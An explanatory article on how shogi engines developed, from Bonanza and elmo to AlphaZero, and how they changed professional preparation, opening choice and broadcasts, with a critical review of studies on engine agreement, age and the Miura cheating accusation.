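# How engines changed professional shogi: the elmo castle and AI-driven openings

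## Shogi and how engines overtook its professionals

Shogi is a two-player Japanese board game related to chess, and a player wins by checkmating the opponent's king. It has few full-time professionals. Yamamura and Hayashi (2022), in *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity*, count 301 between 1968 and 2019. A training league of about 200 young players promotes four a year, and anyone who has not qualified by 26 must leave. Until the late 2000s, computer programs were no match for professionals. In 2013 a program called Ponanza became the first to beat an active professional in an even game, and in 2017 it won both its games against the Meijin, the holder of the game's most valued title. Professionals still play each other for the titles, but they now study with such programs.

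The usual word for a program of this kind is engine. An engine plays by searching through moves and scoring the positions it reaches.

### The game

Each shogi player starts with twenty pieces on a 9-by-9 board. The first player (*sente*) and the second player (*gote*) take turns, and rooks and bishops move as they do in chess. Unlike in chess, players keep the pieces they capture and may later use a turn to place one on almost any empty square as their own, which is called a drop. Because captured pieces can return, the board does not empty out towards the end as a chessboard does. Yamamura and Hayashi found that 0.7% of professional shogi games from 1968 to 2019 were drawn, compared with 53.4% of chess games from 1970 to 2017, and attributed the difference to drops.

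Drops also increase the number of possible moves and positions. A typical position has about 80 legal moves, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at 10⁷¹, compared with 10⁴⁷ for chess.

Much of shogi strategy depends on two short-range pieces that chess lacks, the gold general and the silver general. Each side has two of each. A gold can move to six squares, one step straight forward, straight back, sideways or diagonally forward. A silver can move to five, one step straight forward or along any diagonal. The gold guards the squares beside and directly behind it, so players like to keep golds near the king. The silver can retreat diagonally after advancing, and players more often use it to attack.

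A king left in the middle of the board is an easy target for drops, so players move it to one side and build a castle (*kakoi*) around it from golds and silvers. The choice of side depends on the rook's position. In a static rook opening, the rook stays on or near its starting file, on the player's right, and the king goes left. In a ranging rook opening, the rook moves to the centre or the left, and the king usually goes right, to the area the rook has vacated. Both families have *joseki*, established opening sequences that players study and memorise.

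Two numbers identify a square, file then rank, as seen from the first player's side of the board. Files run from 1 on the right to 9 on the left, and ranks from 1 at the far edge to 9 at the near edge. The first player's king starts on 5-9 and the rook on 2-8. The square 7-8 is on the seventh file from the right, one rank up from the first player's edge.

### How an engine picks a move

To choose a move, a shogi engine tries each legal move, each reply, and so on to some depth, then scores every position it reaches there. It works back from those scores to the current position, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself. The result is the engine's evaluation of the current position, measured in points and positive when the side being evaluated stands better.

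With 80 moves at every turn, an engine could not search far ahead without shortcuts. Kunihito Hoki, a chemist who wrote the engine Bonanza, calculated how much they help in his slides *ゲーム木探索の最適制御* ("Optimal control of game-tree search"). A full search n moves deep, counting each side's move separately, must examine 80ⁿ positions. Alpha-beta pruning drops a line of play as soon as one good reply shows that it cannot affect the choice, which in the ideal case reduces the number to about 8.9ⁿ. Other techniques from computer chess reduce it to about 2.2ⁿ. Bonanza examined half a million positions a second, so in theory it could then search 18 moves ahead in one second. In practice, Hoki found that the number grew as about 3ⁿ in the opening and 5ⁿ in the endgame, so Bonanza searched far less deeply.

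Bonanza's scoring started with material, and capturing a pawn was worth 106 points, a silver 428, a gold 527, a bishop 617 and a rook 700. It also included thousands of adjustments for where pieces stood, especially in relation to the kings. With a king on 8-8, for instance, an enemy gold counted for 450 points on any of six of the eight neighbouring squares, but had a negative value in a far corner of the board.

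Few people have a feel for what 300 points means, so it is common to turn the evaluation v into a winning chance with a logistic curve:

winning chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−v/600))

An evaluation of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning, +100 to about 54%, +200 to about 58%, +500 to about 70% and +1,000 to about 84%. A 100-point mistake changes that chance by about four percentage points in an even position, but by only half a percentage point when one side is already 2,000 points ahead.

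Ogawa and Ikeda (2021), in *Value Function for a more accurate representation of the game situation*, give the same formula with the same 600. This constant is empirical. A short script by Tadao Yamaoka (2021) fits it to recorded evaluations and the results of the games they came from, with 600 as the starting guess. An engine that scores on a different scale would need a different constant.

A bigger limitation is that the percentage assumes the players go on to play like engines. Ogawa and Ikeda took a position that a strong engine, Suisho 4, had scored at +1,260 for the first player after searching a billion positions, which the curve converts to 89%. They then had a much weaker engine, about as strong as a decent amateur, play the position out against itself 100 times. The first player won 35 games. In a second position, scored at +760, or 78%, the games split 50–50. The first result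 is easy to understand because the first player's king was thinly defended and winning required an accurate attack, while the second player's king was solid.

Two hand-picked positions do not show how often this happens. Ogawa and Ikeda also trained a neural network to predict winners from amateur positions, and adding the players' ratings to its input raised its overall accuracy only from 70.00% to 70.05%. The gain was larger late in long games, where a single missed move matters more. So the percentage is a fair guide on average but can be badly off in a sharp position.

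### From human games to the engines' own

Programmers used to set the thousands of adjustable numbers in an engine's evaluation by hand. Hoki's research on controlling chemical reactions gave him the idea of using game records to set them instead. Bonanza's evaluation had about 10,000 of these numbers, which Hoki tuned on 30,000 professional games and 30,000 games from the online site Shogi Club 24.

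The method compares moves. For each recorded position, take the search score s₀ of the move that the human played and the score sₘ of every other legal move m. Then add up

J = Σ T(sₘ − s₀)

over all the alternatives in all the positions, where T is a smoothed step that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from negative to positive. If the step were perfectly sharp, J would simply be the number of times the engine preferred some other move to the one in the record. Adjusting the evaluation to make J smaller makes the engine choose more like strong humans. (Hoki added penalties to keep the numbers from growing without limit or fitting accidents of the data.)

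Training engines to match human moves worked very well, but it had two limits. Later engines scored every combination of a king and two other pieces, which takes tens of millions of numbers, and there were not enough human games to set them all properly. Matching human play also limited how strong an engine could become. Engine developers got past both limits by having the engines produce their own games.

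Shioda and Ito (2020) describe the training method in *５五将棋における自動対戦を用いた評価関数の学習*, a paper on a small 5-by-5 version of shogi. The engine plays itself at a fixed search depth, with occasional random moves to vary the games. The search scores every position in those games, and the logistic curve converts each score into a winning chance, p. A quick evaluation of the same position, with only the immediate captures played out, gives another winning chance, q. Training adjusts the evaluation slightly to move q towards p, so that the quick evaluation gets closer to the result of the full search. The engine then plays new games with the improved evaluation, and the cycle repeats.

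The engine elmo, by Makoto Takizawa, added the result of the game. Its target was

m = (1 − λ)t + λp

where t is 1 if the side in question went on to win and 0 if it lost, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. Training minimises the cross-entropy −m log q − (1 − m) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q equals m. Take a position that the search scores at +300, so that p is about 62%. With λ at 0.5, the target becomes 81% if that side won the game and 31% if it lost. A single result is a noisy signal, since the loser may have blundered fifty moves later. But over hundreds of millions of positions results can correct a bias that the engine's own search would only hand on to the next version.

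Shioda and Ito credit the mixture to Takizawa, and Ito had reason to know, having co-written a 2018 article with him on elmo's development. The 0.5 setting comes from Shioda and Ito's own experiment, and elmo's may have differed. In that experiment, the 5-by-5 engine beat its untrained self 988–12 after one round of training. After the second round, it beat the first-round version 730–270, and by the fifth the margin had narrowed to 511–489. These results are good evidence for the training method as a whole, but the experiment did not test the mixing on its own.

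Most of the strongest engines of this period still evaluated positions by simply adding up table entries, as Nasu (2018) noted in *EUNN*. This method is fast, but it cannot capture a feature whose value depends on several others at once. Nasu proposed a small neural network (NNUE) that runs about as fast on an ordinary processor, and by 2020 many shogi engines had adopted it.

### The matches, 2007 to 2017

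Bonanza won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2006, at its first attempt. On 21 March 2007 it played Akira Watanabe, who held the Ryuo, one of the two top titles. Watanabe won in 112 moves, but the game was closer than many had expected. He said afterwards that he could have lost if Bonanza had defended before going into the endgame. Yamamura and Hayashi report that Watanabe rated engines at about the level of the best amateurs and did not expect them to beat professionals.

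The next prominent player to face an engine was Kunio Yonenaga, a former Meijin who was 68 and retired. Accounts date his loss to either 2011 or 2012 because he lost twice. The engine Bonkras beat him in a fast online game on 21 December 2011, and again on 14 January 2012 in the formal match, the first in the series between professionals and engines that came to be called the Denosen. In both games he opened by moving his king to 6-2, an unusual move meant to take the engine out of its stored openings. Slides by Takenobu Takizawa (2021), a veteran of computer shogi (not the Takizawa who wrote elmo), describe Bonkras as a modified version of Bonanza.

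In the spring of 2013 five active professionals each played one engine:

| Date | Professional | Engine | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Koru Abe | Shueso | Professional |
| 30 March | Shinichi Sato | Ponanza | Engine |
| 6 April | Kohei Funae | Tsutsukana | Engine |
| 13 April | Yasuaki Tsukada | Puella Alpha | Draw |
| 20 April | Hiroyuki Miura | GPS Shogi | Engine |

The engines won 3–1 with one draw. Sato's loss was the historic first, but Miura's probably did more to change minds, because he belonged to class A, the ten players from whom the Meijin's challenger comes. Miura relied on trusted theory. Both sides built a Fortress (*yagura*), a solid static rook formation that had been a main professional opening for decades. The engine attacked first and won in 102 moves.

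GPS Shogi had run on 667 processors and examined 280 million positions a second, so its win could be attributed to its hardware. The 2014 match removed this advantage by limiting each engine to a single six-core computer. The organisers also froze the programs in advance and let the professionals practise against them. The engines still won 4–1. Shioda and Ito note that the engines won every game from 2016 onwards.

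The last Denosen match was in 2017, when Ponanza played Amahiko Sato, the reigning Meijin (not Shinichi Sato, who played in 2013). Ponanza won 2–0, having never lost a Denosen game to a professional.

By then Ponanza was no longer clearly the best engine. The World Computer Shogi Championship of 3–5 May 2017 had 50 entrants. *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)* (Takizawa, 2024) lists elmo first and Ponanza Chainer, a version of Ponanza that used deep learning, second. elmo consisted of an evaluation function and an opening book, and it used the search of another free program, YaneuraOu. Its lead was short, and in November it missed the top five at a different tournament. The elmo castle, a quick and compact formation that static rook players use against ranging rook, takes its name from this engine.

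In December, a DeepMind research group published a much more lopsided result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of shogi and started from random play. A deep neural network proposes promising moves and estimates the expected result, and the search mainly follows those moves and averages the estimates. This method is slow, and AlphaZero searched about 40,000 positions a second, compared with elmo's 35 million.

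AlphaZero overtook elmo after less than two hours of training and finished training after twelve. This speed relied on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, which generated 24 million practice games. In the match, elmo ran on 64 processor threads and AlphaZero on four of the specialised chips, and each had a minute per move. AlphaZero won 90 of the 100 games, lost 8 and drew 2.

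## How professionals train with engines and when they depart from them

New openings used to take years to settle. According to Yamamura and Hayashi, professionals learned mainly from books and the records of famous games until about 1990. Later they searched databases of recent games and met in study groups to try out ideas. Someone had to play a new move in a real game, someone had to find a good reply, and the reply had to work in other people's games. In 2021 Akira Watanabe, who beat Bonanza in 2007 and had practised against engines for 14 years, said that establishing a standard move once took around ten years and now takes a day. He added that the gap in skill between players has narrowed because anyone can use an engine.

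The figures of ten years and one day are one player's impression. The change happened because an engine can suggest a reply to a new move in seconds, and a player can test that reply the same evening without showing the idea to anyone.

### Preparing a line

A player preparing with an engine starts from a position they expect to reach, often one from a recent game. The engine lists several candidate moves with an evaluation for each. The player picks one, looks at the opponent's most likely replies and repeats the comparison after each, building a tree of lines. The player then memorises the most important branches and decides which of the final positions a person could handle.

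Two professionals, Sota Fujii and Kazuki Yamashita, described parts of this routine in News On Japan's *What AI Cannot Replace*, published on 1 December 2026. Fujii was the leading player of the day, and Yamashita, who is six years younger, also helps develop shogi engines. Yamashita began studying records of engine games in the third or fourth grade and often found them more interesting than human games.

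Engine evaluations are often too close to decide between moves. If an engine scores one move at +120 and another at +80, the usual conversion gives winning chances of 55% and 53%, which is little reason to prefer either. In such cases, Yamashita sometimes has engines play each other to see how the game might develop, and looks for a plan that suits his style. These games are better for learning typical plans than for finding the stronger move, because reliably detecting a difference of two percentage points would take several thousand games from each position.

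Engine games can also be hard to learn from. Yoshiharu Habu, who in 1996 became the first player to hold every title, discussed this with Fujii in *対局というコミュニケーション* ("Games as communication"), a conversation published by the business federation Keidanren in April 2022. Habu said that an engine picks the highest-scoring move at each moment, so a run of ten or twenty moves may follow no consistent plan that a person can see. A player who memorises such a run has little to reason from if they forget a move.

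With this kind of preparation, players now move quickly through nearly 100 moves in some games, counting both sides' moves, according to News On Japan. Many games are not much longer than that. Fujii's games in fiscal 2021 averaged about 105 moves when both sides played static rook, based on figures in Kosaku's *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響* ("How the evolution of shogi AI has affected opening choice in official games").

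A prepared line can run this deep only if both players follow it. If an opponent had two playable moves at each of ten turns, a player would need to know 1,024 lines to be ready for all of them. Players can therefore prepare deeply for only a small share of possible games, and eventually one of them plays a move outside that preparation.

In an April 2026 message for the education research institute Recruit Shingaku Soken (2026), Habu said that players who once worked their way into a position by their own thinking could keep thinking when something unexpected happened. Players who rely on an engine's lines can then feel as if a helicopter has dropped them 1,000 metres up a mountain and left them to climb from there, without knowing where they are or which way to go. Even experienced professionals become more likely to make mistakes. Habu recommends learning why each move is good as well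 as the move itself. He does not think that engines weaken players in general, and he finds it quite possible that someone who keeps asking them questions could learn in half a year what used to take five years.

### Sota Fujii

Fujii turned professional on 1 October 2016 at 14, the youngest player ever to do so, and won his first 29 games. In his first ten years he played 562 official games and lost 100, a winning rate of .822 (Junsei Chida, 2026, *藤井聡太24歳、プロ10年562局で「100敗しかしてない」*). As of early December 2026, he holds six of the eight major titles: the Ryuo, Meijin, Oi, Kisei, Kio and Osho (Tamaru, *「下馬評は良くなかった」伊藤匠から王座奪取の広瀬章人39歳*). Akihito Hirose holds the Oza and Takumi Ito the Eio. In November Fujii kept the Ryuo for a sixth year running, winning all four games (Chida, *藤井聡太竜王が圧巻6連覇のウラで*).

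He was already a strong player when he started using engines. He learned shogi at five and joined the bottom grade of the professional training league in September 2012. News On Japan reports that he relied largely on traditional methods until around 2015 or 2016, when he saw how much engines had improved.

Much of Fujii's early training was checkmate problems (*tsume shogi*), composed positions in which the attacker must force mate by giving check on every move. He first entered the national solving championship in first grade, and he won it five times in a row up to 2019. One year he finished five first-round problems and left after about 20 minutes of the 90 allowed.

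In the Keidanren conversation, he said that the patterns in these problems do not carry over directly into games, but that a hard problem can take him several hours, which is good practice for thinking at length about a difficult position. Habu gave the problems more credit because he thought a large store of similar patterns helps a player judge quickly and accurately whether a mate exists.

Nobody can say how strong Fujii would be without engines, because he started using them before his first professional game. But his opponents have engines too, so access to them cannot explain why he wins four games out of five. He may use engines better than his opponents do, and the calculation and judgement he developed before he had one may also help. Watanabe's remark about the narrowing gap probably applies more to the opening than to the rest of the game.

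### When the engine's first choice is not the best choice

Fujii told News On Japan that when an engine offers several promising moves, some appeal to him at once and others look doubtful. He sometimes explores moves the engine has not recommended, and he has found that his intuition can be valuable. An engine can underrate a move because it has not searched far enough, and its score for the move then rises as the player follows the line. A move that is slightly worse against perfect play can also be a good choice against a person. In a difficult position, Fujii said, a player may deliberately choose the move that forces the opponent to make a complicated decision.

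He had explained the principle to Habu in 2022, saying that an evaluation is best read as a measure of how easy a position is for an AI to win. Yamashita applies the same idea when he prepares. A position with a good score has little practical use for a player who does not understand how to exploit it, and a position in which the opponent is likely to struggle may be worth more than its score.

Habu's explanation is more about nerves. People dislike being in check and seeing enemy pieces close in on their king, while an engine has no such fear. A player shown on the broadcast with an 80% chance of winning may feel that the game is much closer. The player can be right, because a single second-best move can cut a 90% chance to 5% or even zero.

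Fujii missed a forced mate in 19 moves on 5 August 2026, in the game against Hirose that decided who would challenge for the Oza. Tamaru describes the ending in *「控室から悲鳴が！」“AI級の藤井聡太”ですら…なぜ“19手詰め”を見落とすのか？*. Professionals watching in another room could see the mate on an engine's display. Fujii used his remaining four minutes and played a different move, and those watching cried out. Hirose won the game and later the title.

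The two players then went over the game for about an hour without mentioning the mate, and Hirose learned of it later from a reporter. Tamaru, a professional, writes that the position did not look like a mate because Fujii had few pieces in hand and Hirose's king had a way out up the board. Someone solving a checkmate problem keeps looking because a solution always exists, but a player in a game first has to suspect that there is a mate. The engine's score was correct, but it did not help a player who had four minutes and no reason to look for a 19-move mate.

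### Why ranging rook survives

Ranging rook is the clearest case of professionals playing a strategy that engines score badly. At the 2015 World Computer Shogi Championship, Kosaku saw several strong engines lower a side's evaluation by roughly 100 to 200 points, and some by more, as soon as it moved its rook across. In an otherwise even position, a drop of 100 to 200 points reduces the chance of winning to 42–46%.

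Engines had not always avoided ranging rook. In 2011, when most of them still learned from human games, Bonkras and Bonanza took the top two places in the championship and often won with it. By 2015 Ponanza was playing static rook in all seven of its games in the final. Its first move was sometimes king to 5-8, which gave up the advantage of moving first but invited the opponent to play ranging rook.

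Low engine scores have driven professionals away from other openings. One is the side pawn opening (*yokofudori*), in which both sides play static rook and one rook captures a pawn next to its own file. It fell from 420 official games in fiscal 2015 (fiscal years start in April) to 94 in fiscal 2021, as engines came to score it worse for the second player. Ranging rook kept much more of its popularity. The table shows the sum of Kosaku's counts for its main forms, including games in which both players moved their rooks across.

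| Fiscal year | Ranging rook games | All games | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,233 | 2,379 | 51.8% |
| 2012 | 1,245 | 2,465 | 50.5% |
| 2013 | 1,149 | 2,370 | 48.5% |
| 2014 | 1,151 | 2,514 | 45.8% |
| 2015 | 1,089 | 2,577 | 42.3% |
| 2016 | 1,100 | 2,666 | 41.3% |
| 2017 | 1,207 | 2,630 | 45.9% |
| 2018 | 1,221 | 2,728 | 44.8% |
| 2019 | 1,222 | 2,775 | 44.0% |
| 2020 | 1,139 | 2,659 | 42.8% |
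| 2021 | 1,093 | 2,721 | 40.2% |

Ranging rook's share among professionals fell by almost twelve percentage points, so Kosaku's conclusion that it has not declined is too strong. But the timing does not point to engines as the main cause. About half of the fall had happened by fiscal 2014, and Kosaku considers engines' influence on opening choice limited until then. Four-fifths had happened by fiscal 2015, the first year in which he sees that influence in the data. The share recovered in 2017 and then fell again, and engines may well have contributed to this second decline.

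The forms of ranging rook that people play also changed. Over the ten years, central rook (rook on the middle file) fell from 459 games to 228, while third-file rook (rook on the third file from the player's left) rose from 274 to 446. The true share of ranging rook is probably somewhat higher throughout than the totals show, because the database used to file games with an early bishop exchange under a static rook heading.

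Kosaku argues that ranging rook has survived because its games last longer. People almost always make mistakes, so a longer game gives a player who starts at a slight disadvantage more chances to recover. In fiscal 2021, the ranging rook games of Tatsuya Sugai, a leading specialist in the opening, averaged about 126 moves, compared with about 105 for Fujii's games with static rook on both sides. This could simply be a difference between the two players, so Kosaku also looks at Fujii's 33 games against ranging rook from fiscal 2019 to 2021, which averaged just under 120 moves.

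The same player's games were about 14 moves longer, or seven for each side. Kosaku does not report how much individual games vary. If the typical variation is around 30 moves, a gap of 14 is about twice its standard error, which suggests a real difference but does not establish one. The two sets of games also cover different years, and one player's games cannot represent the whole profession.

Even if the gap is real, it looks too small to have the effect Kosaku attributes to it. In a simple model, each move adds a random error to the balance of the game. The initial deficit stays the same, while the typical accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of moves. Lengthening the game from 105 moves to 120 makes the accumulated error about 7% larger, which would raise a winning chance of 42% to only about 42.5%. Doubling the size of each error would raise the same 42% to 46%.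 In this model, the important part of Kosaku's argument is that people make bigger mistakes than engines, and they do so in games of any length. A direct test would compare how often the ranging rook side wins against opponents of equal rating, but Kosaku does not give those results.

Specialisation is probably another reason. Sugai moved his rook across in 41 of his 42 games in fiscal 2021, while Fujii never did in his 61. Switching to static rook would gain Sugai a few percentage points at most, and he would give up years of experience to face opponents who know those positions better. Kosaku also says ranging rook makes players feel secure because they seldom lose quickly with it.

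### The accusation against Hiroyuki Miura

Players may prepare with engines as much as they like, but they may not consult one during a game. For a long time the Japan Shogi Association, which runs the professional game, trusted them not to. By 2016 a player could use a smartphone to consult an engine running on a computer elsewhere, and the association still had no specific rule about leaving the board.

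That autumn Miura, who had lost to GPS Shogi in 2013, was due to challenge Watanabe for the Ryuo title. The Japan Times (2016) reported that opponents had grown suspicious because he seemed to leave his seat more often than usual. At a private meeting on 10 October, to which Miura was not invited, Watanabe discussed the matter with six other leading players, including association president Koji Tanigawa and Shota Chida, a professional known for his knowledge of engines. They looked at data indicating that Miura's moves regularly matched an engine's recommendations.

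The association questioned Miura the next day. He denied cheating and said he had left his seat to rest in another room. According to the association, he also offered to skip the title match, and when he did not formally withdraw, it suspended him until the end of the year. The suspension came on 12 October, three days before the match. Miura said through a lawyer that he had provided images showing all the software on his computer and phone, and that the association had not examined them before punishing him.

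An outside panel reported on 26 December that it had found no evidence of cheating. The Japan Times (2016) reported that Tanigawa apologised the next day, let Miura return in January, and announced pay cuts of around 30% for three months for three executives, including himself. Tanigawa resigned in January, and The Japan Times (2017) names Yasumitsu Sato, another elite player, as his successor. The association reached a financial settlement with Miura in May, but another challenger had already played the Ryuo match in his place.

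The same suspicions led to the device rules, which the association announced on 5 October, a week before it suspended Miura. The rules banned smartphones from playing areas and stopped players from leaving the building during a game. BBC's *Japan shogi players face smartphone ban* adds that players would have to keep their phones in lockers, out of reach during breaks. According to The Washington Times (2016), the rules took effect on 14 December, with metal detectors at the entrance and permanent expulsion for anyone caught cheating. The newspaper also says players had to stay in the tournament room, but it cites the BBC, which reported only that they could not leave the venue.

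The data shown at the October meeting concerned Miura's agreement rate, the share of a player's moves that match the engine's first choice. A high rate is weak evidence of cheating. Many positions have only one sensible move, and a player who has prepared with an engine will repeat its choices until the preparation runs out. High rates also occur by chance. Professionals played 2,666 decided games in fiscal 2016, with two players in each. If an honest player reached some very high agreement rate in only one game out of a thousand, it would still happen about five times a year. A high rate over several games would be stronger evidence, but only if nobody had picked those games because they already looked suspicious.

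## What game records show about quality, age and moving first

Agreement rates over many games can show whether a whole profession has changed, though they prove little about a single game. In *The Influence of Shogi AI on Professional Player's Records*, Masashi Saito and Takeshi Ito (2022) used an engine to analyse professional games and found that agreement was significantly higher from around 2017, when strong engines came into wide use. They also measured average loss, the mean number of evaluation points a player loses per move compared with the engine's best move. Average loss changed in the first 40 moves, counting both sides' moves. From move 41 on, it changed only for players in class A, the top class of the Meijin league.

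Both the Japanese and the English abstract say that average loss in the opening rose. Taken literally, this means professionals began to play openings worse just as their moves came closer to the engine's, and only class A, the strongest class, also got worse later in the game. This is hard to believe. Saito and Ito may have recorded losses as negative numbers, which rise towards zero as play improves, or used "rise" (上昇) loosely to mean an improvement. If so, professionals in general improved in the opening, by the engine's standard, and only class A also improved later in the game.

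In a follow-up on top players, Saito and Ito (2023) report that average loss in close positions after the opening had not changed for professionals as a whole. In the same analysis, the nine highest-rated players had significantly higher figures than all professionals in the Meijin league. Stronger players would probably agree more with an engine even if they had never used one. The difference would show that they had learned more from engines only if it had grown after 2017.

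Looking only at close positions makes sense because a player who is far ahead often picks a safe move over the engine's best one, losing evaluation points without risking the game. In *Shogi Player's Rating Estimation Method Using Fewer Game Records*, Takumi Baba and Ito (2019) found that moves in close positions are the best guide to a player's strength. Earlier methods needed about 20 games to estimate strength, while Baba and Ito needed only three or four, using an engine designed to keep the game close.

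### When the engine is both teacher and judge

A player who memorises an engine's opening moves will agree with that engine more often, even without getting better at choosing moves. Suppose each player makes 55 moves in a game, 20 of them in the opening. A player who matches the engine on 50% of the opening moves and 55% of the rest has an overall agreement rate of 53%. If memorisation raises the opening figure to 80% and the rest stays at 55%, the overall rate rises to 64%.

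Average loss has the same weakness in the opening. An engine assigns zero loss to the move it recommends, so a player who copies that move gets a perfect score even when the engine is wrong.

Evaluating moves with a different engine solves only part of the problem. In *Characterization of Sota Fujii's Shogi using Various Shogi AI*, Takatsu, Takada and Hirata (2019) checked 150 of Fujii's early games with three engines, giving each 60 seconds per move. Kristallweizen, the newest and strongest, matched 55–65% of his moves in most months, as did the somewhat older Gikou. For Bonanza, by far the weakest, the most common range was 45–55%. Takatsu and colleagues argue that older engines cannot properly evaluate moves from openings that newer engines produced. Using a stronger engine than the one the players studied with would be fairer, but it still would not show whether a player had worked out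 a good move or remembered it.

How serious a lost point is also depends on the engine. When Takatsu and colleagues had engines play themselves from positions scored at around +500, the side ahead won 95% of the games with Kristallweizen and 83% with Bonanza. An average loss of 50 points therefore indicates worse play on Kristallweizen's scale than on Bonanza's.

Players can also get good results without a high agreement rate. Fujii won 33 of his 38 games with the bishop exchange opening (*kakugawari*), in which the players trade bishops early, though he matched Kristallweizen's first choice only 57% of the time. Takatsu and colleagues explain that in the middle game he often played the engine's second or third choice, which weakened his position only slightly.

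### Understanding or memory

Players of Go, a game of surrounding territory with stones on a grid, went through a similar change at about the same time. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, and Leela, the first freely available program stronger than the best professionals, followed in 2017. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) scored 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. They compared the winning chance after each move with the chance after the program's best move.

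Before Leela's release, a professional's move gave up 2.47 percentage points on average. Afterwards that loss fell by about 0.76 points, or 30.5%. Professionals also chose the program's move more often. The gains were largest early in the game, as they seem to have been in shogi, and younger players improved more than older ones.

Choi and colleagues consider this genuine learning because players could not use programs during their games. They trace most of the improvement to fewer errors (moves that lower the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points) and to a less severe worst mistake in each game. They suggest that learning would show up early in a game because positions are most uncertain then, so players have the most to learn.

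Memorised openings would produce much the same results. A sequence copied from a program contains no big mistakes by the program's standard, and players can use such sequences only near the start of a game. The sample also averages exactly 30 moves per game. Professional Go games often last more than 200 moves, so the study leaves out most of their moves.

In shogi, average loss after the opening did not change, which suggests that memory explains much of the improvement. Good preparation also saves clock time, which should have made later moves slightly better even if players understood no more than before. But if players now face harder positions than before and make mistakes of the same size, they have improved in a way that average loss does not show. The apparent improvement in class A also suggests that the strongest players may have learned more than opening moves.

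A better test would start at the first move in each game that was not in any earlier game or well-known engine line. Researchers could compare average loss over the next 20 moves in games from before and after 2017, using positions of similar difficulty. A lower loss after 2017 would suggest that players understood more, since memorisation alone would not help them there.

### Age and early talent

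Yamamura and Hayashi studied results instead of moves. They divided 88,788 decided games into three periods: 1968–1989, when players learned mainly from books; 1990–2012, when they also had databases; and 2013–2019, when they had strong engines. They then fitted a probit model, a type of regression for outcomes with only two possible values:

P(first player wins) = Φ(b₀ + b₁A + b₂A² + …)

Here A is the first player's age, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The remaining terms cover the second player's age, the tournament, the year, and both players' debut ages, league classes, grades and Elo ratings, which measure strength from past results.

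Debut age serves as a proxy for innate ability. Everyone who held the Meijin title in these years had turned professional as a teenager, while the average debut age was about 21. The proxy is rough because an early debut also reflects early teaching and practice.

Yamamura and Hayashi conclude that in 2013–2019, among players up to 45, each added year of age cut a player's chance of winning by about 2.2 percentage points. They add that age hurt players more than in earlier periods and that debut age mattered less. They think engines partly replace talent, but that older players find it harder to keep up now that strategy changes faster.

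Their own estimates do not support the claim about age. The table gives the coefficients on the first player's age and on age²/100, in percentage points. The last column combines the age terms for both players to show how much a player's chance of winning falls between ages 21 and 45, averaged over moving first and second.

| Period | Games | Age term | Age-squared term | Fall from 21 to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
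| 1968–1989 | 17,881 | −2.3 | +3.1 | 10 points |
| 1990–2012 | 27,933 | −2.2 | +2.4 | 16 points |
| 2013–2019 | 6,416 | −2.2 | +2.2 | 15 points |

The 2.2-point figure is almost the same in all three periods. It also leaves out the squared term, which offsets much of it. With both terms included, a 30-year-old first player lost about 0.9 points from an extra year of age in 2013–2019, compared with 0.8 in 1990–2012 and 0.4 in 1968–1989. So the effect of age grew, but most of the increase came before engines were strong enough to matter.

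Yamamura and Hayashi found a steeper decline because of how they drew their curves. They dropped every term that was not statistically significant, including the first player's squared term for 2013–2019. That term is nearly as large as in 1990–2012, but its estimate is less precise because the later period has far fewer games. They also seem to have made an arithmetic mistake. In a worked example for debut age, they square the five years between 21 and 26 to get 25, but the model requires 26² − 21², which is 235. If they did the same for age, their curves include only a small part of the squared terms' offsetting effect.

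The finding on debut age holds up better. With all terms included and players of every age in the sample, turning professional at 22 instead of 21 lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.5 percentage points in 1968–1989, 0.3 in 1990–2012 and 0.1 in 2013–2019. These differences are small, and the effect began shrinking before engines arrived.

Even a clear change in 2013–2019 would be hard to attribute to engines, because the study has no data on which players used them or how much. The period also starts two years before Kosaku first sees engines' influence in opening choices. The model includes ratings, so it compares players of different ages who have the same rating. A player who gets weaker with age usually loses rating points too, so the age terms capture only the part of the decline that the ratings miss.

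Yamamura and Hayashi also say that engines made players retire earlier, but they infer this from the supposedly steeper decline and give no retirement ages. Only seven players in the 52 years retired before 45 because of poor results.

Yamamura and Hayashi also argue that the divide is growing because ratings in 2018 and 2019 had two peaks, which they suggest represent players who used engines well and players who did not. Takatsu and colleagues counted each of 167 professionals once in June 2019 and found that the largest group was rated between 1500 and 1550, with a mean of 1559 across all players. If Yamamura and Hayashi counted ratings game by game, the upper peak could be there because strong players appear more often, since winners stay in tournaments longer. The Go study is better evidence that younger players gain more from engines, because it compares the quality of moves before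 and after programs became available.

### Winning chances on screen

Engines also changed what spectators see. According to the trade magazine *B-maga* (2023), the public broadcaster NHK shows each player's winning chance during televised games. The engine developers Shiba and Noda note in their slides *将棋AIの進化と最前線* ("The evolution and front line of shogi AI") that Kristallweizen, which Shiba helped develop, appears in YouTube broadcasts by the Asahi and Mainichi newspapers. These displays let amateurs who cannot judge a position see at once who is ahead and when a move has changed the game.

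Yamamura and Hayashi say these displays helped make professional shogi more popular because viewers can follow a game without understanding the position. This is plausible, but they give no audience figures, and the displays spread at about the same time as Fujii's rise. Takatsu and colleagues credit his debut with setting off a shogi boom, which would have increased audiences even without a percentage on the screen. Comparing similar programmes with and without the display would help separate the two effects.

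Sasaki and Seki (2024) write in *将棋解説文の構成要素を考慮した解説文生成手法の検討* ("Generating shogi commentary from its component parts") that engine scores and suggested lines entertain viewers but are not enough as commentary. They trained a language model on about 700,000 items of commentary to describe positions in words, including the castles, openings and likely continuations. Its commentary was as good as that of human commentators on several of these components.

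### Moving first

At the World Computer Shogi Championship of 3–5 May 2026, engines moving first won 83.9% of the time in the final league, The Asahi Shimbun reported. Eight of the 55 entrants reached the final and played each other once, for a total of 28 games. With a draw counted as half a win, 83.9% is 23.5 wins. Hisui, a first-time entrant written by the engineer Yuhei Omori, finished level with Ryfamate on five wins and took the title on a tiebreak.

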